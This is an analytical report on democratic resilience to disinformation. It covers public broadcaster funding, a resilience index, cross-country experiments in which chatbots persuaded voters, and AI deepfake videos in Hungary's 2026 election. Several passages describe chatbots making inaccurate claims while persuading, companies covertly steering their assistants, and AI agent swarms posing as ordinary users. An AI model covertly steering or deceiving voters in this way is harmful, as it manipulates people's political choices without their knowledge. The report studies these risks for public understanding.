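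Dislike of the other side is probably more dangerous for an election authority than disagreement over policy. People can disagree sharply about taxes and still accept that the other side won. They find it much harder to accept a count that puts people they regard as enemies in power, and a fabricated video of ballot-stuffing gives them a reason to reject it.

### Money for public broadcasters

On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to cut the annual household licence fee from 335 francs to 200 and exempt businesses from it. *Popular initiative to halve SRG funding clearly rejected* (Zeller, 2026) reports that 61.95% voted against, on a turnout of 55.8%. From 2029, the cut would have roughly halved the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation's income from the fee, which DW describes as the highest in the world.

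Early polls had pointed to a narrow win for the proposal, but according to SwissCommunity's *Vote of confidence for public broadcaster*, no canton supported it. Even among voters under 35, 61% rejected it. Party mattered more than age. About 77% of supporters of the Swiss People's Party, the conservative party behind the proposal, voted for the cut, while supporters of the other major parties clearly opposed it.

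Public support prevented a collapse in the broadcaster's funding, but the funding will still fall steadily. The government had offered its own cuts as an alternative, and these will lower the household fee to 312 francs in 2027 and 300 in 2029, about 10% below today's level. The government will also exempt 80% of the businesses that pay value-added tax from the fee.

Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, has also cut 309 posts, a tenth of its workforce, and expects to cut more, according to the Reuters Institute's *Finland* (2026). The national news agency, STT, cut over a quarter of its editorial staff after the country's largest publisher cancelled its subscription. In the United States, Congress has ended federal funding for public broadcasting.

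These cuts don't immediately lower a country's score, because the index measures how many people watch public television, not how many reporters it employs. Funding per head would reflect the cuts sooner, but it is also a flawed measure. The Swiss broadcaster serves four language regions, so the same amount of money buys less there than in a country with one language. A government that has captured its broadcaster may also fund it generously.

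### Which countries could change groups

Britain is the country most likely to change groups. Humprecht and colleagues placed it in the resilient group with the Nordic countries, but British trust in news has dropped five points in a year and is now about the same as Hungary's in 2018 (29%). Because the grouping method squares differences, a large drop in trust could be enough to separate Britain from Finland. Britain wouldn't necessarily join Italy and Greece, since the BBC still counts in its favour. Falling trust in other countries also reduces the effect, because every score is relative to the average.

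Finland would almost certainly keep its position on the index. Trust in news there has fallen four points in a year to 63%, but that is still among the highest of the 48 markets. Television has kept most of its audience, with weekly use for news down 9 points since 2018, compared with 20 points for print. Finns' trust in their government has also dropped, but the index doesn't measure that.

The United States was already in a group of its own, and the end of federal broadcasting funds moves it further from the others. Poland's place depends mainly on media capture. Peißker and colleagues grouped it with Hungary using data from when Law and Justice governed, but that party lost power in 2023. A new capture score could separate the two countries even if Poles' trust in the news hadn't changed. Neither set of groups included Brazil, Taiwan or Romania, so they have no earlier position to compare.

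### The missing indicator

The index measures social media use but nothing about AI. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) shows what an AI indicator might look like. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) points out that use is not rising in Britain and the United States.

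These users are more likely than typical voters to be young, to follow the news closely and to be on the far left or far right. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, 18% among the heaviest news consumers, 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Many of them presumably have firm political views already, which may limit how far a chatbot can move them for now. That would change if the habit spread to people who pay little attention to politics.

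It isn't obvious whether an index should count chatbot use as a weakness. Hungarians and Romanians, who have little trust in the news, often ask chatbots how reliable a source is. If a government's allies own most of the outlets, a chatbot could be the most independent source many people consult if it draws on foreign reporting, or it could repeat whatever those outlets publish. Researchers would have to test the answers in each language before deciding whether to add or subtract points for chatbot use.

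Across the surveyed markets, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, including 44% of those who use chatbots and 17% of those who don't. National levels of trust and use are also much more closely correlated for chatbots than for social media. People come across news on social media while doing something else, but they generally have to choose to ask a chatbot for it. In Britain only 6% trust news from AI, so Britons' suspicion may protect them from chatbots for a while, even though their distrust of the news lowers the country's score on the index.

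The 10% figure, which covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, also omits the AI summaries at the top of search results. By March 2026 Google had introduced those summaries in every surveyed market except France, though it switches them off for some searches about breaking news. Total use of assistants matters as well as use for news, because a company that covertly steers its assistant could reach people who use it only for work or recipes. In six markets, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

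Roughly four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they often or always click through to a news source, although publishers worry that chatbot users never reach the original reporting. Only 9% of respondents in 27 markets use chatbots for news at all, so those who often or always click through make up just 4% of all respondents, compared with 19% for search engines. Chatbot users are also more likely than search users to say they click to verify something. People tend to overstate such conscientious habits in surveys, and the four-in-ten figure could fall as less curious people start using chatbots for news.

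A deeper problem is that the index treats each country as a separate case with its own media, even though countries rely on the same few foreign-owned assistants. When an American company changes its model, the change can reach Finland and Brazil on the same day. Because the index scores countries relative to one another, it can't show a harm that affects them all equally.

The index could even score dependence on a single AI assistant as a strength. If 60% of a country got its news from one assistant, that would look like a large shared audience. But each user gets a private answer, and two neighbours who ask about the same candidate may be told different things and have no easy way of knowing it.

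National conditions would still affect what happens next. Countries differ in how many people rely on AI assistants, how much people trust them, how many companies supply the assistants, and whether a regulator can make those companies hand over records. A revised index could measure all four. Surveys already cover the first two, but the last two would require researchers to examine market shares and the law in each country.

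## Chatbot persuasion experiments compared across countries

Even a revised index would not measure how far chatbots can change people's minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested this before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The results are almost the reverse of what one would expect from the index. Americans, whom it ranks as the most vulnerable to disinformation, moved least, while Canadians, who are in its resilient group, moved more than three times as far.

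### How the experiments worked

The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, with 2,306 people from two online survey panels. Participants first rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). A change of one scale point does not mean a change of one percent of the vote. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half picked a personal quality, such as integrity. Everyone explained their choice in their own words.

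Lin and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. The chatbot received the person's rating and written answers, could search the internet, and had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, participants gave their rating again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but published accounts differ on whether they knew it would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, then explained the chatbot's real instructions in a debriefing. So the experiment measured how people respond to a persuader they have reason to think is impartial, and a chatbot that carried a campaign's logo might be less persuasive.

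The later experiments, with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, were mostly similar, but everyone discussed a policy. The researchers also tested what made the chatbots persuasive by taking away one method at a time. Half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles talked to a chatbot that had to argue without facts and evidence. Another quarter of the Poles talked to one that didn't tailor its arguments to them, and a further quarter to one that had no advice on how to persuade. The main results for the standard chatbot therefore come from only 766 Canadians and 523 Poles.

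### Where opinions moved most

The main measure is the difference in final ratings between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. It combines movement in both directions, so it is roughly twice the effect of either chatbot alone.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the resilience index | Most vulnerable | Resilient group | With Hungary, in the extended version |
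| People who met the standard chatbot | 2,306 | 766 | 523 |
| Gap between the opposing chatbots | 2.9 points | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Average effect of one chatbot | About 1.4 points | About 5 points | About 5 points |
| Gap when the chatbot avoided facts | Not tested | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |

Press reports often blur this distinction. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an average shift of ten points in Canada and Poland, but that is the size of the gap, not the effect of one chatbot on an average voter. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports a shift of up to ten points among opposition supporters, which is closer to a separate result on voting intentions. Among people who had not planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate, the share who said they would do so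 rose by about ten percentage points.

The press also disagrees about which Americans moved more. Smithsonian magazine and The Star report that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Smithsonian magazine reports that Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses the two groups. The paper's data support the first version. The gap between the chatbots was wider among people who leaned towards Trump, and Lin and colleagues describe the pro-Trump chatbot as "directionally less effective" in *Peer Review File* (2025), their published exchange with the journal's referees. The difference between the groups was small, though, and is weak evidence about whether one party's voters are generally easier to persuade.

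The American chatbots also had to persuade their own candidate's supporters to vote and the other candidate's supporters not to. To discourage voting, they could argue, for example, that a single vote makes no difference or that abstaining is a form of protest. Among their own candidate's supporters, the stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect, which is mildly reassuring for election authorities worried about AI being used to suppress turnout.

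A smaller experiment in Massachusetts shows that Americans can be much easier to persuade than the presidential results suggest. In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss Ballot Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs, with about 500 people. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards "yes" compared with a control group, whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. By comparison, Trump supporters moved 3.9 points when a chatbot argued for Harris. Among people without extreme views on the drugs question, the gap between the "yes" and "no" chatbots was 22.7 points. Strong supporters were harder to move, dropping 5.6 points.

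There were only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on them could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Even 6 points is above the presidential figure.

### How long the effect lasted

Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again an average of 41 days later, and 84% replied. They estimate that about a third of the original effect remained. If everyone who didn't reply had returned to their old opinion, the figure would be a quarter. They didn't measure persistence in Canada or Poland.

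The estimate is uncertain. The obvious method is to compare the two groups again at follow-up. By that method, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot still liked Harris more, but the gap was 26% of its original size and not statistically different from zero. Because the initial effect was small and there were fewer participants, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

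Lin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on another method, which they had registered in advance. It tests whether the people who changed most during the conversation also had later ratings that differed most from their first. But people don't answer a 0–100 question in exactly the same way each time. Suppose a man whose real opinion is 80 carelessly answers 76 at the start, then 80 both after the conversation and in October. The method would count him as having moved four points and stayed there, even though he never changed his mind. The researchers adjusted for people's first ratings, but that doesn't remove the problem, because a careless first answer is still a poor guide to someone's real opinion. Their simulations don't test for it either, because they assumed that the first rating was exact. A third is a reasonable guess, but it may be too high.

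### How accurate the chatbots were

To check the chatbots' claims, Lin and colleagues had another AI model, made by Perplexity, score each message's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a separate set of news articles, its scores agreed with those of professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But it sometimes marked down opinions as if they were errors. For example, it gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency on the grounds that the passage was subjective and heavily biased.

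The chatbots for right-leaning candidates scored lower for accuracy in all three countries. The difference was 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada with the standard chatbot. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries, which fairly describes the American result but overstates the Canadian one. Twelve other AI models showed the same imbalance when asked to write opening messages for Harris and Trump, so it wasn't specific to one product.

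Inaccurate messages were no more persuasive than accurate ones, but factual claims mattered, whether true or false. When the chatbot could not make them, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Preventing it from tailoring its arguments made no clear difference.

This limits what courts and fact-checkers can do. A chatbot that uses true statements selectively may be just as persuasive as one that makes false statements. A court that can order the removal of false statements has no grounds to act against such a chatbot, and a fact-checker could only point out what it omitted.

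### Why Americans moved less

Part of the difference between countries comes from how the experiments were designed. Half of the Americans discussed a candidate's character, which was less persuasive than discussing policy. Among those who discussed policy, as everyone did in the other two countries, the gap was about 3.8 points. The American chatbots may also have been less persuasive because they praised a candidate to opponents while telling them not to vote, an instruction the researchers dropped for Canada. Neither difference seems large enough to raise 3.8 points to 10, but nobody has tested the effect of the second.

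The choice of AI model probably doesn't explain the difference. Canadians talked to one of three models and Poles to one of two, and the models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. The timing, if anything, makes the result more surprising, because these voters were much closer to election day than the Americans had been, and most people have usually made up their minds by then. Lin and colleagues added the two experiments after receiving referees' reports, one of them dated 17 April 2025. Canada voted on 28 April, and Poland held its first round on 18 May.

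The samples also differed in how much they trusted AI, but this difference does not match the results. Within each country, people who trusted AI more tended to be persuaded more, yet average trust was lowest in Canada, at 42 on a 0–100 scale, compared with 54 in the United States and 58 in Poland.

Fixed partisan views are the explanation that matters most for forecasts, because they would mean that polarization protects a country from persuasion while making it more vulnerable to disinformation. Some evidence supports this explanation. Many of the Americans started at or near 0 or 100, and their first ratings, together with which chatbot they talked to, accounted for 94% of the variation in their final ratings, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. The American chatbots also didn't change people's feelings towards the Democrats and Republicans. In Canada, people who talked to a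 chatbot arguing for a party leader felt two to four points warmer towards that party than people who heard the case for the other side. In Poland, they felt about five points warmer towards the candidate's voters, which is close to a direct measure of affective polarization.

But Poland does not fit this theory well. Reiljan found more partisan hostility in central-eastern Europe than in the United States, and Poland's presidential election set a liberal against a nationalist whose camps have a long and bitter rivalry. If hostility protected people from persuasion, Poles should have been about as hard to persuade as Americans. In all three countries, the chatbots also had more effect on people who opposed the candidate being promoted than on those who already supported that candidate. This is partly because supporters had little room to become more supportive, but it also shows that opponents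 could be persuaded.

*Peer Review File* shows that a referee raised the issue of polarization. Besides the mixed messages, Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, and that two-party contests may differ from multi-party ones. The first suggestion fits well with the importance of facts. If a chatbot persuades by telling people things they didn't know, it should have less new information to give about Trump, who had dominated American news for nine years, than about the regulation of psychedelic drugs. Prior knowledge would also explain why people more involved in politics moved less in all the experiments.

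On the other hand, some Canadian and Polish politicians were also familiar. Rafał Trzaskowski had narrowly lost the previous Polish presidential election, while his new opponent, Karol Nawrocki, had never run for office before. The chatbots arguing for each man moved people by almost the same amount. This is a weak test, because participants rated the two men on a single scale, and a new fact about Nawrocki could help either side.

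Polarization and familiarity probably both matter, but they are hard to separate because a polarizing leader soon becomes famous. The Massachusetts result suggests that any protection depends on the particular contest rather than the country. Voters who are hard to sway on Trump may be easy to sway in a referendum, a party primary or a race for county judge, where they have little information and no party label to guide them. These contests also tend to get the least news coverage. If a public broadcaster or local newspaper explained the ballot beforehand, chatbots might have less to add, though none of these experiments tested that.

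Experiments in three countries cannot show why the results differed between them. Canada and Poland differ from the United States in their party systems, their candidates, the timing of the experiment and the chatbot's instructions, so the difference in results has at least four possible explanations. Each country's experiment also covered only one national election, and an election with other candidates might have given a different result. Akbulut and colleagues also found differences between countries, but the United States is the only country that appears in both their studies and these experiments. A better test would use identical chatbots in many contests, including American races between unknown candidates and foreign elections with a leader as famous as Trump.

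The experiments so far give no reason to use the resilience index to predict persuasion. Canada and Poland score far apart on it, but chatbots shifted voters by the same amount in both countries.

### Whether voters would ever meet such a chatbot

All the participants had joined a survey panel and agreed to take part in a study. About 94% of the Americans who reached the conversation finished it. A campaign would have to find voters who don't already support it and hold their attention for eight minutes, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge would be a major challenge. Television ads don't require viewers to agree to a conversation, but they are much less persuasive per person. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of these ads on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

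Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, argues for this reason that the main limit on AI persuasion is exposure. If so, a more persuasive chatbot does little for a campaign that can't get people to talk to it. The figures on use are consistent with his view. Few conversations with Claude concerned elections, even shortly before the midterms, and people who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely already. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch have also documented public dislike of campaigns that use AI to contact voters. A party that openly canvasses with chatbots could annoy more people than it wins over, so parties may be tempted to hide their use of them.

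More persuasive AI would make each conversation more effective, but it would not remove this bottleneck. The models in the three national experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. In a separate study that Vargiu and Nai describe, Hackenburg and another team tested 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points with every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Training a model to persuade had a larger effect, making it up to 50% more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every available advantage could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at first. The same methods made chatbots less accurate.

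Those results concern policy issues, so they can't simply be combined with the results on candidates. In the 2026 contest between AI systems and elite debaters, both sides spoke to listeners who had agreed to stay.

People who reject the bottleneck argument point to two ways around it. One is to send swarms of AI agents that pose as ordinary users and join discussions where people already spend their time. Nobody has to choose to talk to a campaign, and public dislike of AI outreach doesn't matter if people can't recognise it. But someone scrolling past a stranger's comment gives it a few seconds rather than eight minutes. The large effects in these experiments came from long, factual replies to a person's own arguments, so a swarm would have to draw people into such exchanges to have a similar effect. It might instead work by making an opinion look popular, which these experiments did not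 measure.

The other way is through the assistants people already use every day, which would almost completely solve the problem of reach. But in the stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by only 1 point, while a single openly persuasive conversation, which needed people's attention, moved it by 21. The evidence currently favors Simon's side of the argument, but even a very small effect could matter if it reached enough people.

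### A rough estimate for a whole electorate

Reach matters because the average lasting shift across an electorate is the share of voters reached, multiplied by the average shift among those voters, multiplied by the share of that shift that lasts.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 10% of voters, which would be a remarkable success. The American shift of 1.4 points can represent a polarized country, and the Canadian shift of 5 points an unpolarized one. Assume that a third of the effect lasts in both, although only the American experiment measured how much lasted.

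| | Polarized country | Unpolarized country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters reached | 10% | 10% |
| Shift from one chatbot | 1.4 points | 5 points |
| Share that lasts | One third | One third |
| **Average movement across all voters** | **0.05 points** | **0.17 points** |

The campaign in the polarized country could make up the difference by reaching 36% of voters instead of 10%. A country where people spend a lot of time on social media and trust no common source of news may give campaigns more opportunities to reach voters, which could cancel out the advantage of having voters who are hard to persuade.

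By the same calculation, covert steering with a 1-point effect could produce an average movement of 0.34 points, twice the figure for the unpolarized country. This is because 34% of people used generative AI every week in six markets surveyed in 2025. The calculation assumes that every assistant they used was steered in the same direction, and that each user moved by 1 point and stayed there while the steering continued. Steering every assistant the same way is an extreme assumption, since rival companies would all have to cooperate without anyone noticing. It would be more plausible in a country where one assistant had most of the market, or where a government could give orders to all the companies.

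Someone who moves from 20 to 25 on the scale still prefers the same candidate and will vote the same way, so a better starting point for estimating votes is how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4. In Canada, the chatbot for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, raised his share by 5.0 points, and the one for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his by 7.2. Assuming the same reach and persistence as before, these effects amount to between 5 and 7 votes in every 10,000 in the United States and between 17 and 24 in Canada.

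Even these numbers are probably too high. People don't always vote as they tell a researcher they will, and other messages compete for their attention during a campaign. If both sides used chatbots and reached the same number of people, most of the effect would cancel out, leaving 2 votes in 10,000 in the American case and 7 in the Canadian one. A few votes in 10,000 can decide only an exceptionally close election.

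The danger to an election is greater if only one side has the means to reach voters, for example because it controls the state's databases or has the support of a technology company. Outsiders also know less about reach than about any other number in this calculation. The company that runs a chatbot can count how many people discussed an election with it and see what it told them. An election authority with no right to see those records would have to judge a disputed result without them.

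## Hungary: AI campaigning by a government that controlled the media

Reaching voters is the hardest part of a chatbot campaign, but Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary could already reach almost everyone. When the country voted on 12 April 2026, his party, Fidesz, controlled public television and radio, and its allies owned much of the private press. Fidesz had also until recently been by far the biggest political advertiser on Facebook and Google. It used generative AI heavily too, but lost the election by almost 20 percentage points.

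### Who controlled the news

Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and used it to pass a media law that created a Media Council. Parliament elects the council's members by a two-thirds vote, which normally forces rival parties to agree on candidates, but Fidesz had enough votes to fill all five seats itself.

Nemeth (2025), in *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, describes how the council used its powers. In 2011 it blocked a merger between the foreign publishers Axel Springer and Ringier, which then had to sell many of their titles. Investors friendly to Fidesz ended up with a large part of the market. Between 2018 and 2021, three quarters of the council's tenders went to radio stations that served Fidesz's interests. Hundreds of pro-government outlets came under a single foundation, KESMA. The authorities classified its creation as a matter of national strategic importance,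 so nobody investigated whether it harmed competition. State advertising went largely to friendly outlets rather than critical ones.

Public media dismissed more than 1,600 journalists and other staff after 2010. Editors told the remaining reporters which words to use, and ministry press officers told them what to leave out. Between February and July 2025, government politicians received 73% of politicians' airtime on the main evening news. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because governments make a lot of news, but the programme also consistently portrayed government politicians favourably and mentioned the main opposition party, Tisza, almost only in connection with scandals. One bulletin used an AI-generated propaganda video from a pro-government group without making clear which pictures came from it.

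Hungarian law required public media to be independent and balanced. Nemeth judged that the law met the European Union's standards for public broadcasting, but that the broadcaster had no effective independence. A forecaster who looked only at the law would have rated the broadcaster far too highly.

Independent reporting survived mostly online, on news sites such as Telex, 444 and 24.hu and investigative outlets such as Direkt36 and Átlátszó. CMPF, a European research centre on media pluralism, describes the pressure on them in *Hungary 2026* (2026). The government's Sovereignty Protection Office investigated Telex over possible foreign funding, and prosecutors opened a criminal case against the owner of 24.hu's publisher. In 2025 a government-affiliated company bought most of Ringier's remaining Hungarian business. That year only 22% of Hungarians trusted most news most of the time, the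 lowest figure in the Reuters Institute's survey. Hungary also came last in the extended resilience index, but distrust may protect people when the government controls so much of the news.

### The AI campaign

The AI videos illustrated claims that Fidesz was already making, above all that Tisza would drag Hungary into Russia's war with Ukraine on the orders of Brussels and Kyiv. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) records who posted the main videos and how often people played them. The National Resistance Movement, which posted several, presented itself as separate from Fidesz, but one of its founders was a candidate on Fidesz's list.

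| What the video showed | First posted | Posted by | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon attack on Tisza | 10 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | 28 million |
| Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, announcing pension cuts | 28 October 2025 | Fidesz's campaign chief, Balázs Orbán | 500,000 |
| Magyar and a colleague seizing a young man at home for the army | 31 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | 10 million |
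| A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing harmful gifts | Before Christmas 2025 | National Resistance Movement | 17 million |
| Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, phoning Magyar with orders | 4 February 2026 | Viktor Orbán, then the National Resistance Movement | 5.5 million |
| A soldier's execution while his daughter waits for him | 18 February 2026 | Fidesz's Budapest branch, then the national party | 1.5 million by 10 March |

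The 28 million plays must include many repeats, because Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters. The Santa Claus video was played 17 million times, and its paid advertising reached at least 1.9 million different people. Money seems to have mattered more for reach than realism did. Hungarians played the cartoon, which was promoted by six paid advertisements, about 18 times as often as the execution video that became famous abroad.

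The pension video was the most deceptive of the six. It used a realistic imitation of Magyar's voice and face to attribute to him statements that came from other people associated with his party. Magyar announced that he would file a criminal complaint. The conscription video combined AI with a genuine clip of Magyar's colleague Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, cut so that he seemed to call for compulsory military service. In the full sentence, he said the situation in Hungary did not require it.

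Two Facebook pages of unknown origin, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran 473 advertisements between them and concentrated on the constituency where the justice minister was standing. Four of their war videos each received at least 182,000 plays in a constituency with about 76,000 voters.

The opposition also made AI campaign material, but far less of it. An outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller opposition party, posted six realistic AI videos in which invented Hungarians living abroad said they would vote for Fidesz and then laughed mockingly. Tisza mostly used more ordinary distortions, such as misleading price statistics.

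Russian operations were small compared with the government's. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary*, a pre-election brief based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, examined three stories that researchers had traced to a Russian group called Storm-1516. New websites made unfounded accusations against two Tisza politicians and a priest critical of Orbán. Facebook advertising brought two of the stories to around 100,000 people each, and the mainstream media ignored them. Another Russian network posted in English on X, where few Hungarians would see the posts, and suspicious email accounts then sent many of them to Lakmusz. The operators may have hoped that a fact-check would bring the posts a larger audience.

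### The result and the surveys

Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the radical-right party Mi Hazánk won the other six. Orbán had governed for 16 consecutive years.

Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, has published the most detailed study of why Fidesz's messages failed. The study cites polling in which 46% of Hungarians saw war as an immediate danger in 2025 but 29% did in 2026, although Fidesz was warning of war almost every day. In Political Capital's own survey, 62% of the public rejected Fidesz's central claim that Kyiv and its Western allies wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, while 78% of government supporters accepted it.

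In the same survey, the polling company Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March, and 73% said they had come across political videos on social media that they believed were made or manipulated with AI. Political Capital's later study gives this as 73% of social media users, but Demény and colleagues report it as a share of everyone interviewed. Among Tisza supporters, 88% said they had seen such videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. People can only report the fakes they recognise, so Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer or may have taken more of them for real. Age may also contribute to the gap, since older people reported seeing fewer.

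Of those who had seen such videos, 37% said they had believed one and only later learned it was artificial. Others may have been fooled without finding out. About 90% of all respondents considered the political use of AI-generated or manipulated videos entirely unacceptable. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, treats this disapproval as a key reason for the campaign's limited success, but the link is weak because people can object to a technique and still be affected by it, as many are by advertising.

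### Why the message stopped working

Tisza talked about living standards, corruption, schools and hospitals, which voters could judge from experience. Ágnes Urbán, who directs the research group Mérték Media Monitor, said in Lakmusz's *Experts' takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026) that a forecast based on economic data had come fairly close to Fidesz's vote. She concluded that researchers may have overestimated the effect of propaganda a little. But one good forecast could be luck, and Social Europe (2026) points out that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new. Fidesz had won in 2014, 2018 and 2022 by blaming such problems on outsiders. Frustration can build up over 16 years, but that doesn't explain why voters now had a viable alternative to Fidesz.

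Magyar, a Fidesz insider who broke with the government in 2024, gave them an alternative. Within months his new party, Tisza, won 30% in the European elections. In a Medián poll in June 2025, 53% considered him competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Earlier opposition parties had never overcome the belief that Orbán was bound to win.

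This explanation is the most convincing because Magyar was ahead on both questions before Fidesz and its allies posted any of the videos in the table, and before Facebook and Google stopped taking political advertisements. Whatever changed voters' minds about the two men had largely happened by then. Péter Krekó, Political Capital's director, traces the change to a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. The scandal badly damaged Fidesz, which had built its campaigns on morality.

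Political Capital also credits Magyar with prebunking, which means warning people of a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. Researchers have tested prebunking in trials elsewhere, but here a party leader used it during a campaign. Magyar drew on leaks and his knowledge of Fidesz's methods to announce which smears to expect. When they came, his supporters could treat them as proof that he had been right. Journalists and security experts also warned of Russian plans in advance, and Urbán believes their warnings gave the public surprisingly strong immunity.

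Nobody measured this effect by comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who hadn't. The Russian stories were also so crude that they might have failed anyway. Political Capital names itself among the organisations that exposed Russian activity, so it is partly assessing its own work. A politician who expects an accurate story about himself can also use the same method to dismiss it in advance. Voters need independent journalists to tell them which warnings to believe, and Hungary still had some.

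The war message in particular may have failed because voters were already saturated with it. In 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, more than half of voters believed that the opposition would send men to the front, according to Krekó. By 2024 public television was showing which parts of Budapest a nuclear bomb would destroy, and Urbán argues that nothing after that could sound more frightening. She also thinks Fidesz used AI too early and too crudely. People learned what AI fakes looked like months before the vote, from images released in autumn 2025, including one of Magyar on a leash.

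Facebook figures fit this account. Magyar's 50 most popular posts between mid-January and mid-March drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's, although Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms. But Magyar was also more popular by then, and popular politicians attract more attention whether or not people are tired of their opponents.

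Control of the media may have harmed Fidesz in another way. Friendly pollsters kept reporting a comfortable lead, and according to Political Capital, much of the party believed them. Better-informed leaders might have dropped the war message and talked about hospitals.

### The ban on political advertising

By early October 2025, Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, had stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union. Both companies chose to stop because new EU rules were about to require more transparency about who paid for the ads and whom they targeted. In the first nine months of the year, Fidesz-linked politicians, government bodies, media and proxy groups spent €9.2 million on political advertising on the two companies' platforms in Hungary, 87% of the total. Everyone else spent about €1.4 million.

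Political Capital concludes that the ban substantially reduced Fidesz's advantage and made online competition more equal. However, fact-checkers found that official accounts of Fidesz candidates placed hundreds of advertisements after it began. Meta usually removed such material only after it had reached hundreds of thousands of people or more, and the advertiser could then submit it again. Meta classified the Santa Claus advertisements as political only after they had finished running.

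Both accounts can be right. The National Resistance Movement spent at least €62,000 in the first month of the ban, while Fidesz's whole network had averaged about €1 million a month before it. Other groups also evaded the ban, so the total spent in evading it was higher, but EDMO found that the volume of advertising fell. The ban ended the constant repetition that Hungarians remembered from earlier campaigns, when they could hardly watch a YouTube video without seeing a government message. It did much less to stop a determined group from showing one video to a large part of the electorate.

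The ban probably mattered less than Urbán suggests when he says its importance is hard to overestimate. Magyar had already overtaken Orbán in polls from June 2025, when Fidesz could still advertise freely. Fidesz had also spent more on online advertising than anyone else in Europe in 2024 and still did worse than it expected. The ban probably did make it harder for Fidesz to recover. Urbán believes the party would otherwise have spent enormous sums on discrediting Tisza's candidates one by one.

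A ban might not have the same effect in other countries. Tisza could do without advertising because Magyar was very good at attracting attention for free. A less engaging challenger facing the same government-controlled television channels might need paid advertisements to become known, and a ban would then protect the government. Hungary's government also had no control over the decision to ban them. Parliament had not implemented the EU rules, so a national regulator could not have enforced them.

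### Would a different AI campaign have worked?

Fidesz's defeat does not show that Hungarians are resistant to AI. In *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, Fülöp and Teczár (2026) write that nobody can prove that disinformation, or its failure, decided an election, though they work at Lakmusz and could easily have claimed some credit. We can't know how Fidesz would have done if it had run the same campaign without AI. It might have won 33%, or 39%.

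The nearest comparison is with 2022, when Fidesz won with control of much the same media and a similar message about war. Generative AI was new to the campaign in 2026, and Fidesz lost, so AI didn't make up for the party's other problems. But the challenger, the state of the war and the advertising rules had also changed, and comparing two elections can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of AI.

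The surveys don't settle the matter either. In them, 78% of government supporters accept the war claim and most other people reject it. The claim may have persuaded nobody new, or it may have kept wavering Fidesz voters from leaving. People who stop believing a party's central message also tend to stop supporting the party, so they no longer count among its supporters. A better test would compare the change in Fidesz's vote since 2022 in the justice minister's constituency with the change in similar ones nearby. The war advertisements were so concentrated in the minister's constituency that a strong effect might be visible, although other local advertising would complicate the comparison.

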